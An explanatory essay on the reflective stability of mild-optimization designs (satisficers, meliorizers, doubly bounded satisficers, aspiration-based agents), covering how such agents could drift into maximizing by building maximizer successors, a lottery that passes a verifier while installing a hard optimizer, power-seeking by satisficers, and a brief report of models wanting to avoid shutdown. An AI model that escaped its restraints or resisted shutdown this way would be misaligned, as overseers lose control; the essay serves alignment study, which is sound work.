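# Reflective stability of quantilizers and other mild-optimization proposals

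## What it means for a mild optimizer to keep its mildness

Mild optimization means pursuing a goal well enough, without searching for the most extreme way to achieve it. In the usual example, from the *Mild optimization* entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, someone asks a very capable AI to paint one car pink. A mild optimizer paints the car and stops. A maximizer, which always picks the option with the highest expected utility, might fill galaxies with pink cars or use vast resources to improve the twentieth decimal place of its score.

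Mild optimizers include satisficers, which accept any plan that reaches a set threshold, and quantilizers, which pick at random from the better plans in a trusted collection. These rules govern the agent's current decisions, but a capable agent can also determine how later decisions are made by rewriting its own code, building a second agent, or delegating part of the job. If it delegates to a maximizer, the people who relied on its restraint lose it. Researchers call a decision rule reflectively stable if it survives such choices.

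### Why a capped goal is not a mild one

A utility function assigns a number to every outcome. The expected utility of a plan is the average of those numbers, weighted by each outcome's probability under the plan. The plan may be a single action or a policy, which fixes in advance what the agent will do in every situation it might face.

Suppose the designers choose a utility function that gives 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. A second pink car adds no utility, but the AI still has reason to go on after the first, because it can never be quite certain that the first car is pink. The camera may be faulty, or someone may repaint the car tomorrow. Under this utility function, the expected utility of a policy is the probability that it leaves at least one pink car, so a policy with a probability of 0.9999 outranks one with 0.999. A maximizer will use any amount of energy or money,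 and cause any amount of disruption, to gain that extra 0.0009, since none of these appear in the utility function. Then it will look for 0.99999. *Mild optimization* takes the argument to its limit. If for every plan there is a slightly better one that needs one more erg of energy (a tiny amount), the agent has reason to use up all the energy in the universe.

The same thing happens in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, the 2016 research agenda of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI alignment. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues imagine an AI instructed to make only 1,000 paperclips. It uses every resource and trick it has to make sure that there really are 1,000 and that its sensors did not give it a false count.

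A search that hard would do no damage if the utility function matched its designers' wishes exactly, but in practice they write down a proxy that may differ from what they want. Goodhart's law is the tendency of a proxy to diverge from the true goal when an agent optimizes it hard. Taylor and colleagues quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell on one way this happens: a system whose objective depends on only some of the variables will often push the others to extreme values, and people may care about one of those. Their own example is an AI that learns the concept "screwdriver" from 10,000 examples and then produces extremely tiny screwdrivers because they are cheaper to make. Penalizing side effects does not solve the problem by itself, since an agent can also minimize side effects too hard.

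Mildness requires a limit on how hard the agent searches, and most designs put that limit in the decision rule, outside the utility function. A successor may therefore lack the limit, because an agent usually judges a possible successor by the outcomes it expects from it, and the utility function assigns no value to restraint itself.

### Successors, consistency and stability

A successor is any later decision-maker that an agent brings about. An AI that edits its own code or builds another AI creates a successor, but so does an agent that delegates a sub-task. *Mild optimization* gives simpler examples, such as installing a thermostat, which forces one part of the world toward a target. Maximizing can also return within the agent's own thinking, at any of the many steps where taking the top-ranked option is as easy as taking a random good one. Limiting the agent's effort does not prevent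 this. *Mild optimization* notes that a sufficiently advanced human intelligence will at some point start building an artificial general intelligence to avoid doing the work itself, because building one takes only a bounded amount of effort.

The standard definition of stability comes from MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Reflective stability*. An agent is reflectively stable in some regard if, when it can choose how to build a successor or change its own code, it will only produce successors that think similarly in that regard. Reflective consistency asks for less. Take any property M of a decision rule, such as mildness:

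- The rule is reflectively consistent if it approves of at least one successor that has M, such as a copy of the agent itself.
- The rule is reflectively stable if every successor it approves of has M.

A satisficer with a threshold of 0.95 might be able to build either another satisficer that would succeed with probability 0.96 or a maximizer that would succeed with probability 0.99. Both reach the threshold, so it may build either one. Its rule is consistent because it permits building another satisficer, but it is not stable because it also permits building the maximizer.

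Some rules fail even the weaker test. Causal decision theory tells an agent to choose by the effects its act will cause. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor has already filled some boxes with money according to what it expects the agent to choose, and an agent that foresees such a situation does better by changing how it chooses. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) cites this as a case in which a decision theory fails by its own standards. By contrast, an agent that wants as many paperclips as possible builds only successors that want the same. Its goal is stable, which shows that a stable property need not be a good one.

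The phrase "in some regard" is important here. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom*, imagines offering Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi refuses because he foresees that he would kill after taking it, and he ranks that outcome low. This is a reason to expect an agent to preserve its goals, but not obviously a reason to expect it to preserve its mildness. A satisficer that wants one pink car can build a maximizer that also wants one pink car, so the successor has the same goal but not the restraint.

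There is also little reason to expect lost mildness to return. Yudkowsky distinguishes flaws that a self-improving AI would fix along the way, such as being bad at poker, from features such as a wrong goal, which self-improvement does not correct. Lost mildness resembles a wrong goal because a maximizer will ordinarily rate a milder successor as worse for achieving its goal. Even a small chance of losing mildness at each generation therefore adds up. As an illustration with invented numbers, if each new successor of a mild agent has a 1 percent chance of being a maximizer, and maximizers build only maximizers, the chance that the 100th successor is still mild is about 37 percent.

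The alignment researcher Jeremy Gillen uses a narrower definition of stability. It applies to an agent whose decision process includes some safeguard against Goodhart's law, such as choosing at random among good plans. The agent is reflectively stable if it almost never follows a plan that gets around the safeguard, for example by building an optimizer that does not randomize. Everything else about the agent may change. The word "almost" matters because an agent that chooses at random will occasionally draw a bad plan. Under Yudkowsky's strict wording, such an agent would fail if even one of the plans it might draw built a maximizer. Gillen's test is probably more useful for mild designs. It also shows why mildness is hard to keep. The default way to achieve a difficult task involves creating new optimization procedures, and these will not have the safeguard unless something puts it there.

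### What the theory of tiling agents showed

The formal study of these questions is called tiling. Yudkowsky's *Tiling agents theory* describes it as the theory of self-modifying agents whose successors are very similar to themselves, like repeating tiles on a plane. It began with *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013), which modeled agents that approve the construction of highly similar agents with similar goals. These agents act only on what they can prove, and the most straightforward version of the model runs into a problem from mathematical logic. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) explains that the agent would like to argue that its successor reasons much as it does, that its own reasoning is sound, and that the successor's reasoning is therefore sound too. But by Löb's theorem, if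 a formal system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", it can already prove the statement. An agent that could prove that whatever it proves is true could therefore prove anything, including falsehoods. The agent also cannot avoid this problem by working out in advance everything its successor will do, because a successor it could predict so completely would be no smarter than itself.

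Partial solutions followed. Fallenstein and Soares found that certain proof-based agents can approve similar successors in environments about which they can prove some basic facts. Soares then proved that causal graphs with a specific structure are one such environment, in work that MIRI's *New report* (2014) introduced. Researchers are still working on the logical obstacle. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) showed that several standard logics of knowledge and belief are subject to it, and offered two that are not.

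Agents that reason with probabilities avoid the obstacle, as Stuart Armstrong noticed in 2013, and Demski and colleagues sketch tiling theorems for them. Their agents follow updateless decision theory, which recommends whatever the agent would have wanted to commit to before it learned what situation it was in. In the simplest proof, any policy that includes self-modification is matched with one that has the same outward behavior but no self-modification. Under the second policy, the agent only pretends to modify itself, then acts as the modified agent would have acted. If utility depends only on outward behavior, the two policies have equal expected utility, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

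The theorem helps mild optimization less than one might hope. Its agents are maximizers, so it shows only that maximizing persists. An agent with no strict preference for changing itself may also be indifferent, and the theorem doesn't rule out an indifferent agent changing itself. Demski and colleagues are unsatisfied with the result because a single calculation picks the whole policy at once, which leaves no later decision-maker for the agent to trust. Their second theorem lets the agent choose one action at a time, but it assumes that the agent's separate choices never work against each other.

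### The other-izer problem

Arbital's *Other-izing* describes the "other-izer" problem, which is to find an alternative to maximizing, satisficing and meliorizing that would suit an agent with limited computing power and be reflectively stable. Nobody has found such a decision rule, and "other-izer" is a placeholder name for it.

Maximizing, satisficing and meliorizing each have a flaw. A real agent cannot maximize, because it cannot compute the expected utility of every possible action. A satisficer is easier to build but can be wasteful. If its threshold is 0.95 and it has found a policy worth 0.98, it may follow a worthless policy about 3 percent of the time, because the mixture still reaches 0.95. A meliorizer keeps its current policy until it finds one with higher expected utility, which is a realistic way for a limited agent to work. It can approve of another meliorizer as its successor,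 but it may also accept becoming a maximizer as an improvement.

Arbital asks that the new rule be at least reflectively consistent and preferably stable. *Mild optimization* also asks for an adjustable setting that controls how hard the agent optimizes. This setting has to persist too, or a mild agent could build a slightly less mild one, which could build one less mild still. An agent that builds an equally mild helper might still count as solving its task mildly, but one that builds a hard optimizer should not, however little effort it takes. The entry calls this the key subproblem of mild optimization.

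MIRI's 2016 agenda listed mild optimization among eight research topics and called it "a wide-open field of study". Taylor and colleagues observed that many AI systems of the time were mild only because they lacked the resources and ability to optimize harder, and that designers could rely on this less as systems improved. It was unclear how to measure optimization, and therefore how to penalize too much of it. Engineers used ad hoc versions of mild optimization, such as stopping a learning algorithm before it fitted the quirks of its training data, or limiting how far ahead a computer chess player could search so that people would enjoy the game. For future work, the agenda suggested penalizing displays of high intelligence in a way that still let the system finish its task quickly and with little waste. It also suggested using video games with deliberate glitches to test whether an agent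 exploits them.

The agenda also sets a long-term standard that a safety measure should not depend on the system's inability to come up with a particular strategy. An agent does not meet this standard if it stays mild only because it has not yet thought of building a maximizer as its successor.

An analysis of any proposed design therefore has to answer three questions. The first is whether the decision rule ever permits the agent to create a maximizer. The second is whether the agent prefers, tolerates or rejects that option when it is available. An agent that tolerates maximizers may build one by chance or for convenience, while an agent that prefers them will look for opportunities to build one. The third is which assumption the result depends on. The first theorem of Demski and colleagues would fail in a world that rewarded agents for rewriting themselves, and a proof that some mild agent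 rejects maximizers will also depend on a premise, which may be harder to guarantee than the mildness was.

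## The satisficer, which accepts becoming a maximizer

A satisficer accepts any policy whose expected utility reaches its threshold, t. Suppose its utility function, U, counts paperclips and t is 9. A policy with a 90 percent chance of making ten paperclips, and otherwise none, has an expected utility of 9, so the satisficer can follow it without needing to make an eleventh paperclip or keep recounting the ten. In *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, Stuart Armstrong (2011) granted that this makes the design attractive but argued that the restraint would not last in an agent able to rewrite itself.

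### Armstrong's argument

Take an agent A whose decisions affect U. Armstrong's starting point is a comparison between two versions of it:

E[U if A maximizes U] ≥ E[U if A satisfices U]

Here E is the expected value. The satisficing version sometimes passes over the option with the highest expected utility, which can only lower the expected utility it gets.

Suppose the satisficer has found a strategy whose expected utility reaches its threshold t. It could instead turn itself into a maximizer, which would either carry out the same strategy or replace it with a better one. The expected utility would still be at least t, so the satisficer's rule permits this change.

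Rewriting itself as a maximizer may also be easier for the agent than carrying out its original strategy, which could be long and complicated. An agent that routinely edits its own code might need only one short change, and could leave the rest of the work to the new version. Armstrong concluded that people should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximizers, unless "exceedingly well programmed criteria" ban every variant of this move.

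The comparison at the start assumes that other agents don't penalize the agent specifically for being a maximizer, which is the one exception Armstrong allows for. Ordinary opposition is not enough, because a maximizer would take it into account. The comparison also assumes that the maximizing version can find the best option. With limited computing power it can only search harder, and the resources this uses may outweigh the gains.

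The successor must also maximize a quantity that covers everything the satisficer needs. If a satisficer needs an expected amount N1 of one good and N2 of another, a maximizer of the first good alone might leave too little of the second. Armstrong combined the two requirements into a single score, the smaller of U1 − N1 and U2 − N2, where U1 and U2 are the amounts of each good. Any policy with an expected score of at least zero meets both thresholds, and a maximizer of that score will find such a policy if there is one.

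Even with all the conditions met, the comparison shows only that a satisficer tolerates becoming a maximizer. In *Agents that don't become maximisers* (2017), Armstrong traced this to the difference between ">" and "≥". A maximizer picks policy p over policy q if p has strictly higher expected utility (">"). A satisficer checks only whether a policy passes the threshold, and on that test p does at least as well as q ("≥"). A satisficer may therefore do whatever a maximizer would do, but the reverse is not true. The point about ease makes becoming a maximizer likely only if the agent tends to choose easy plans, which the definition of a satisficer doesn't specify.

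Blocking a satisficer's access to its own code would not remove the problem. Commenters on Armstrong's post noted that a satisficer could build a separate maximizer to gather resources, and that this maximizer might continue unsupervised after the satisficer had met its goal.

### A game show in which the satisficer has to change

A commenter called BruceyB supplied a case for a stronger claim, that a satisficer sometimes needs to become a maximizer. Sally the Satisficer has a threshold of 9 paperclips and appears on a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she turns those down she gets 10. Once she has won, the offer of 9 meets her threshold, so she takes it. Before the toss, she can work out what each version of herself would receive:

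| | Loses the toss | Wins the toss | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sally stays a satisficer | 8 | 9 | 8.5 |
| Sally becomes a maximizer | 8 | 10 | 9 |

Only the second row reaches 9, so Sally rewrites herself. Armstrong added the example to the post.

BruceyB assumes that Sally cannot refuse an acceptable prize. Strictly, her rule also permits waiting for the 10, but if she takes the 9 with probability r, her expected total is 9 − r/2, which is below her threshold of 9 for any r above zero. The coin need not be fair. If the probability of winning is p, the satisficer expects 8 + p and the maximizer 8 + 2p, so the example works whenever p is at least one half and less than 1.

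The problem arises because Sally applies the same threshold before and after the toss. Before the toss, she needs 10 paperclips from winning to make up for the 8 she would get from losing. Once she has won, she no longer has to make up for the losing case, so 9 is enough.

This shows that Sally has to change, but not that she has to become a maximizer. A satisficer with a threshold of 10 would also turn down the first prize and expect 9 paperclips in total, but Sally doesn't have that option in BruceyB's example. Becoming a maximizer is still the more general fix, because it works even when an agent cannot foresee where its threshold will cause trouble.

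The example also helps clarify a disagreement about whether satisficers are reflectively consistent, which requires only that an agent can approve of keeping its own decision rule. According to Arbital, they are. Armstrong disagrees in *Not all non-maximisers become maximisers* (2017), because a satisficer will prefer to become a maximizer in some situations. Sally partly fits both descriptions, since she rejects an exact copy of herself, which is worth only 8.5, but would approve of a satisficer with a higher threshold.

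### Objections to the argument

Several commenters thought Armstrong had put the threshold in the wrong place. If an agent wants nine paperclips, they argued, its utility function should give no credit for a tenth. Armstrong's satisficer averages over the possible outcomes and then compares the average with 9, whereas a capped agent counts at most nine paperclips in each outcome before averaging. Suppose a gamble has a 10^-100 chance of making 10^101 paperclips and otherwise makes none. The expected number is ten, so the satisficer may accept. The capped agent values the gamble at almost nothing and prefers nine certain paperclips. It would also have no reason to rewrite itself on the game show, since a tenth paperclip adds nothing and both versions of Sally are worth 8.5.

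Armstrong replied that the capped agent is already a maximizer and, like the agent that wanted a pink car, would never be certain enough of success to stop. Armstrong thought the remaining disagreement was only about words, since one kind of satisficer tends to become a maximizer and the other is one from the start. The objector agreed. Ignoring absurd gambles is an advantage of the capped design, but it does not make the design mild.

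Another objection is that a satisficer whose expected utility is already above its threshold has no reason to change anything. Armstrong answered that an agent in that position would have no reason to do anything else either. To be useful, a satisficer must at some point expect to fall short if it does nothing, and becoming a maximizer is then one way to make up the shortfall. The objection does show that the agent is under no pressure to change when another adequate plan is available, but not that it would refuse to. Requiring that expected utility never fall below the threshold again does not help either. Armstrong noted that an agent under that requirement could blind itself or switch itself off on reaching the threshold, because without new information its estimate could never drop.

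One objection to the game-show example is that an updateless Sally, who commits to a whole strategy before the toss, would choose "if I win, refuse the first prize", expect 9 paperclips, and leave her code unchanged. Armstrong accepted this but concluded that in such situations an updateless satisficer already behaves as a maximizer would. If it could not work out every strategy ahead of time, it might also become a maximizer as a precaution. A commenter answered that an updateless satisficer still differs from a maximizer whenever several strategies pass the threshold, because it can choose among them in its original way. Only one of Sally's strategies reaches 9, but a satisficer with an easier target has many acceptable strategies, so its behavior depends on how it chooses among them.

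### How a satisficer chooses among acceptable plans

The definition of a satisficer leaves that choice open. Armstrong (2015), in *Defining a limited satisficer*, called satisficers underdefined because many pathological behaviors are compatible with the design. A threshold on expected utility doesn't guarantee that the agent will make the least effort or disturb the world no more than necessary, though people tend to picture it that way. As one commenter pointed out, if making ten paperclips is acceptable with or without killing everyone, the agent may take whichever option its search finds first.

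The commenter Vaniver proposed making the search order part of the satisficer's definition. The agent would consider plans one at a time and take the first that passed the threshold, and its designers would order the plans by effort and harmful side effects. An agent meant to keep a room at the right brightness would consider adjusting the curtains very early, long before launching a satellite to block the sun. It would almost certainly never get to a mission to destroy the sun.

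Whether this keeps the agent mild depends on where "become a maximizer" falls in the order. If effort means only the agent's own work, a short edit to its code comes near the top, as in Armstrong's argument. The edit comes near the bottom if the measure includes everything the new maximizer would do, but then the designers need to predict and score the actions of a successor that may be smarter than the agent. A strict ordering also brings back maximizing in another form, because finding the acceptable plan with the least effort and harm is itself an optimization problem. Vaniver suggested that plans should only generally increase in effort, which keeps the search simple but allows an occasional drastic plan to come early.

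### The meliorizer

A meliorizer gives up its current policy only for a better one. It has no fixed threshold, so its standard rises with each improvement. According to Arbital, it has the same weakness as the satisficer.

A numerical example suggests that the meliorizer is less mild than the satisficer. Suppose each agent has a policy worth 0.96 and discovers that it could become a maximizer worth 0.99. A satisficer with a threshold of 0.95 may make the change or ignore it, but the meliorizer has a reason to make it, because 0.99 is an improvement. A satisficer may also stop looking once it has an acceptable policy, and so never discover the option, while a meliorizer always has a reason to keep looking. The meliorizer would decline to become a maximizer only if it expected no gain, perhaps because the rewrite was risky or its current policy was already the best available.

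### Armstrong's designs for a limited satisficer

Armstrong responded to the loose definition by stating the missing restraint explicitly. *Defining a limited satisficer* uses "satisficer" informally, for an agent that pursues a goal without making huge changes to the world, and lists properties such an agent should have. A satisficer with goal u should not effectively help a u-maximizer or effectively resist an agent trying to minimize u. Its existence should make little difference to agents with unrelated goals, and they should gain little by trading with it or changing its goal.

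An agent that met this list would not build a u-maximizer, since building one is a very effective way to help a u-maximizer. But the list describes the desired behavior without giving a decision rule that would produce it. A commenter pointed out that an ordinary satisficer would fail the test about resistance, because it would use everything it had to fight a u-minimizer that threatened to push it below its threshold. Armstrong agreed that this was the kind of behavior to avoid, and said the threshold should depend on how hard the goal is to achieve.

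Shortly afterwards, *Creating a satisficer* (Armstrong, 2015) proposed a possible mechanism involving two AIs, a designer that creates the satisficer and a verifier whose only decision is whether to allow it to exist. The designer's goal is to increase u and decrease another quantity, v, but it does not know what u and v are and can affect the world only through the satisficer. The verifier's goal is to increase v, with a very small weight on u. A satisficer that raised v would work against the designer's goal, and the verifier would veto one that lowered v, but raising u serves both goals. Since v could be almost anything, an approved satisficer should increase u while leaving the rest of the world roughly unchanged.

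Jessica Taylor, later the lead author of MIRI's 2016 agenda, found a gap in this plan, commenting as jessicata. The two AIs check only the expected value of v, and a lottery can keep that value fixed while changing the world completely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that v would be 20 if nobody interfered, 100 if a v-maximizer took over the world, and −100 if a v-minimizer did. A system that handed the world to the maximizer with probability 0.6 and to the minimizer with probability 0.4 would leave the expected value at 20. Taylor described a version of this lottery that works for nearly every possible v at once. That version passes the test but is certain to put a hard optimizer in charge, most likely one whose goal is far from human values.

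Taylor also worried that none of the candidates for v might resemble what people care about, in which case a satisficer could destroy human values without changing the expected value of any v. Armstrong replied that it would first have to kill or disable people, which would make the world easier for a later v-maximizer to control and so count as a large impact. This is a reasonable answer to the worry about a direct attack on humanity, but it does not address the lottery. Taylor thought the design might still be useful if the candidates for v gave real weight to human values, but that is a substantial assumption to add to a design meant to avoid specifying them.

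### Power-seeking without a maximizer

In 2021 the alignment researcher Alex Turner argued that a satisficer could be dangerous even if it never created a maximizer. The argument concerns power, meaning the ability to bring about many different outcomes, and it rests on a property called retargetability. A decision process is retargetable if changing its utility function redirects it toward different outcomes.

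In a small example of the argument, a robot can either switch itself off or stay on and then bring about one of two other outcomes. The three outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0, which can be assigned in six ways. A maximizer switches off in the two cases where doing so is worth 10 and stays on in the other four. A satisficer with a threshold of 8 makes the same choices, because only the outcome worth 10 is acceptable. With a threshold of 5, it picks at random between the two acceptable outcomes, but averaged over the six cases, it still stays on two-thirds of the time. Lowering the threshold doesn't change this average because staying on gives access to more of the outcomes that might be acceptable.

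*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) gave the general result that retargetability is sufficient for power-seeking tendencies across a range of decision rules. Turner's post of the same name listed satisficers, "as I formalized them", among the designs covered. His formalized satisficer picks uniformly at random among the acceptable options. This matters a good deal, because if the robot followed Vaniver's proposal and always considered switching off first, then with a threshold of 5 it would switch off in four of the six cases.

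The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* that theorems of this kind do not establish what arguments for an AI catastrophe need, which is that agents with a wide variety of goals will seek enough power to disempower humanity. The example above has a gap of this sort, because it counts all six utility functions equally, while designers choose theirs deliberately and may know that it favors switching off. The result is therefore a better reason not to rely on a low threshold to make an agent safe than it is a basis for predicting what a particular AI will do.

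### Whether current models behave as satisficers

Recent formal work has not overturned Armstrong's argument, and the tiling theorems of Demski and colleagues do not cover satisficers. Jemal Young's *What concrete mechanisms could lead to AI models having open-ended goals* (February 2026) raises a newer, empirical challenge. Young observed that AI models appeared to satisfice. They finished a task and stopped, and did not seem to reason about how to become more certain that they had succeeded. Young concluded that the idea of an AI becoming a maximizer to reduce its uncertainty had no empirical support so far.

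Others disputed how much this meant. One commenter argued that a goal such as "be helpful" has no natural stopping point. Young answered that developers already train models to be helpful and "they stop just fine". The commenter attributed this to limited capability, such as difficulty using long contexts, and expected a more capable model with the same values to maximize. Another commenter thought people would ask capable AIs to make the world much better, which is an open-ended task from the start. Young recalled a study by Palisade, an AI safety research group, in which models expressed a wish to avoid shutdown so they could complete their task.

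Young's observation counts mainly against the capped maximizer, which would use up resources to make sure it has nine paperclips. Armstrong's satisficer does not need that extra certainty. It can stop after most tasks and still accept a maximizer as its successor when one is easy to create. A test for this could give a model a task it can do adequately by itself, along with an easy way to pass the task to a system that optimizes much harder, and record how often the model passes it on.

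## Agents with a target they must not exceed

A satisficer will accept a maximizer as its successor because the satisficer's rule sets a floor for expected utility but no ceiling. An obvious fix is to add a ceiling, so that a successor can also fail by exceeding it. This excludes the simplest kind of maximizer, but it is much harder to exclude a powerful agent that never stops working to hit the target exactly.

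### Armstrong's doubly bounded satisficer

In 2017 Armstrong described the doubly bounded satisficer, an agent that must keep the expected value of its utility function U between two bounds, q and r. If U counts paperclips and the bounds are 9 and 11, a maximizer that would make a million paperclips falls outside them, as does a broken machine that would make none. The agent will therefore not turn itself into a maximizer of U unless the highest expected value it could get lies within the bounds.

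In Armstrong's example, a computer draws two numbers uniformly at random between 0 and 1. The agent picks one, and that number is its utility. Picking at random gives an average of 1/2, and always picking the higher number gives 2/3. The agent can therefore pick at random if the band is narrow and around 1/2, but has to maximize or come very close to it if the band is narrow and around 2/3.

Armstrong also considered an intermediate policy that takes the higher number if both exceed 1/2 and otherwise picks one at random.

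- Both numbers exceed 1/2, with probability 1/4. The higher one averages 5/6.
- Only one number exceeds 1/2, with probability 1/2. A random pick averages 1/2.
- Neither number exceeds 1/2, with probability 1/4. A random pick averages 1/4.

The expected utility is 1/4 × 5/6 + 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 1/4 = 25/48, or about 0.52. Armstrong's post gives 19/48, because it uses 1/3 in place of 5/6. That figure cannot be right, since picking at random yields 1/2 on average and this policy does at least as well. The error doesn't affect Armstrong's point that no natural utility function would lead a maximizer to this policy, so the agent can do something other than maximize.

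The agent can also become a maximizer of a different function. Let U′ be 1 if U ends up inside the band and 0 otherwise. Armstrong noted that without uncertainty, the agent can become a maximizer of U′. A little uncertainty need not prevent this. Suppose the band is 9 to 11 and a possible successor would make exactly ten paperclips with probability 0.999 and none otherwise. Its expected total is 9.99, so the agent may build it. The successor then has the same reason to keep going as the AI that wanted one pink car.

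Not every maximizer of U′ is acceptable. In the game with a narrow band around 1/2, both numbers will usually fall outside the band, and U′ then ranks them equally. A successor that breaks such ties at random averages about 1/2, as required, but one that takes the higher number averages about 2/3 and fails. The agent therefore has to check what a successor does when it cannot hit the band. Unfortunately, successors with more control over the outcome pass this check more easily, because they miss the band less often.

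The ceiling also makes the game-show problem worse. Suppose Sally gets 8 paperclips if she loses the toss and can choose 9 or 10 if she wins, and her target band is 9 to 9.5. Before the toss, the only plan within the band is to take 10 if she wins, which averages 9. But after winning, 10 is over her ceiling, so she takes 9, which lowers her average to 8.5. To keep her average within the band, she has to become an agent that will take 10 after winning, even though 10 is above the ceiling.

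Oddly, such an agent may also avoid information. Armstrong's clearest example is an agent whose set of acceptable values has a gap. Suppose it accepts an expected utility below 0.2 or above 0.8, and a coin toss will lead it to a policy worth 0.1 or one worth 0.9. Either policy is acceptable after the toss, but before the toss the expected utility is 0.5, which is not. If the agent cannot rewrite itself first, it would prefer not to learn the result.

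### Aspiration-based agents

A fixed band causes trouble because the right target changes as events unfold. Since 2023, Jobst Heitzig, a mathematician at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, has worked with colleagues on agents that adjust their target, called an aspiration, as they go. *Aspiration-based Q-learning* (Dumas and Heitzig, 2023) offered the idea as a response to Armstrong's argument. A satisficer harvesting apples aims for at least a certain number, whereas an aspiration-based agent aims for that number on average.

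The quantity an agent might steer toward a target value doesn't have to measure anything good. *Aspiration-based designs 2. Formal framework, basic algorithm* (2024) gives global mean temperature and a client's body mass as examples. Heitzig's team doubts that anyone can write down a utility function that is safe to maximize, so it avoids using one.

Before acting, the agent uses its model of the world to calculate the lowest and highest expected totals it could still reach from each state, and after each action in that state. These form a range. In each state, it then takes six steps:

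1. Give every available action its own target. This is the current target if it lies within the action's range, and otherwise the nearest end of that range.
2. Pick one action whose target is at or below the current target, and another whose target is at or above it.
3. Calculate the probability of taking the higher action that makes the average of the two targets equal the current one.
4. Choose between the two actions with that probability.
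5. Carry out the chosen action and observe the new state.
6. Set the new target at the same relative position in the new state's range as the action's target had in the action's range.

In the team's example, a household robot has to bring home 2.5 apples on average. It can walk to the market, take public transport, which gets there in time with probability 2/3, or stay at home. At the market it can buy one or two packs of three apples each.

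| Action | Lowest expected total | Highest expected total | Action's target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Take public transport | 2 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the robot picks staying at home as the lower action and public transport as the higher one. The target for public transport is already 2.5, so the robot takes it with certainty. That target is a quarter of the way from 2 to 4, so if the robot reaches the market, where the range is 3 to 6, its new target is a quarter of the way from 3 to 6, or 3.75. It buys two packs with probability 1/4 and one pack with probability 3/4. Since it reaches the market only two-thirds of the time, it averages 2/3 × 3.75 = 2.5 apples.

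Heitzig's team proved that this always works if the model's predictions are correct and the first target is within reach. The proof works backward from the end of the task and covers worlds that have finitely many states and cannot return to an earlier state. Step 3 makes the average match the target when the agent chooses between two actions. Step 6 does the same when an action's outcome is random, because an action's range is the average of the ranges that may follow it, plus the action's own yield. For example, if each later target is a quarter of the way along its range, their average plus that yield is a quarter of the way along the action's range.

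The same adjustment solves Sally's problem. Entering the game is worth between 8.5 and 9 paperclips, depending on what she does if she wins. If her target is 9, it is at the top of that range, so after she wins it moves to the top of the new range, which is 10, and she refuses the first prize. If her target is 8.75, it is halfway up the range, so after winning she tosses a second coin to choose between 9 and 10. She doesn't need to rewrite herself in either case.

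The guarantee covers only the average, so a much cruder agent could also meet it by using a single lottery to decide whether to maximize or minimize for the whole task, with the odds chosen to give the right mean. The team calls this "catastrophic for safety". An agent told to restore the pre-industrial climate might choose at random between causing an ice age and causing a runaway greenhouse effect. Steps 1 and 2 are meant to avoid such extremes by keeping each action's target close to the current one.

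They do not always succeed. Suppose the robot had picked walking and staying at home. Neither range contains 2.5, so it would walk with probability 5/6 and, if it did, would then aim for 3 apples, the fewest it could buy. From then on it would act as a minimizer. Likewise, an agent that takes an action whose whole range lies below its target will act as a maximizer from then on, although nobody has changed its code. The team suggests calculating the ranges from two more moderate policies instead of the maximizing and minimizing ones.

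### Several targets, and the freedom to choose among actions

*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) extends the method to goals that involve several quantities, such as buying ten oranges or apples in any combination for at most one euro each. The target is now a region in a space with one dimension for each quantity, and the agent must bring the vector of expected totals inside it.

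The exact set of reachable totals can have a complicated shape, so the agent uses a simpler shape inside it. For two quantities, this is a triangle whose corners are the results of three reference policies. In each state, the agent picks one action freely and several others that can bring the average back toward the target, then gives the free choice the highest probability the goal allows. The guarantee still holds, and computation grows only in proportion to the number of possible transitions between states. The search for reference policies is the only step without a proven bound, but in numerical trials on random decision trees, the number of attempts grew roughly in proportion to the number of quantities.

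The regions can shrink as the task proceeds, so for a single quantity, an agent that begins as a satisficer, with a floor and no effective ceiling, can acquire a ceiling later. Dima and colleagues note that it then avoids maximizing in more situations than a satisficer would. A satisficer that rewrites itself drifts toward maximizing.

Many policies can meet the same target, so designers can favor safer ones. One proposed criterion penalizes states from which the agent could make the future very unpredictable, through a fault or on purpose. Another penalizes behavior that differs from a default policy, such as one learned by watching people do similar work. The agent should not minimize these penalties outright, because that would bring back hard optimization. Dima and colleagues instead have it choose actions at random, with safer actions more likely.

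Simple safety criteria can also cause the extreme actions they are meant to discourage. Heitzig's team considered an agent that has a week to collect fourteen apples and can harvest or eat up to six a day. One criterion, meant to keep the agent's targets away from the ends of their ranges, made it harvest six apples on each of the first two days. Another, meant to keep the daily changes small, made it do nothing for four days and harvest two apples on the fifth, so it had to harvest six on each of the last two. The agent ended up with exactly fourteen apples in both cases.

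### Experiments with agents that learn

The algorithm above starts with a correct model of the world. Dumas and Heitzig had earlier tried to build agents that learn from rewards by trial and error, using versions of Q-learning, in which an agent estimates the long-run value of each action.

The initial design used a parameter, λ, to set how far between the worst and best actions the agent aims at every step. The agent minimizes expected return when λ is 0 and maximizes it when λ is 1. However, λ has no fixed relation to the return the agent achieves. In one small environment the expected return was 20λ², so a λ of 0.5 gave 5 out of a possible 20. An agent with λ below 1 never quite maximizes, but it may come close enough to exploit flaws in its reward.

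They next gave the agent an overall target and subtracted each reward from it as the reward arrived. This can leave the agent with a target it cannot reach. In their example the target is 10, but half the time the first move leads to a total of 15, which the agent cannot reduce. Otherwise it finishes on 10, so its average is 12.5. Rescaling the target, as in step 6 above, solves the problem in theory.

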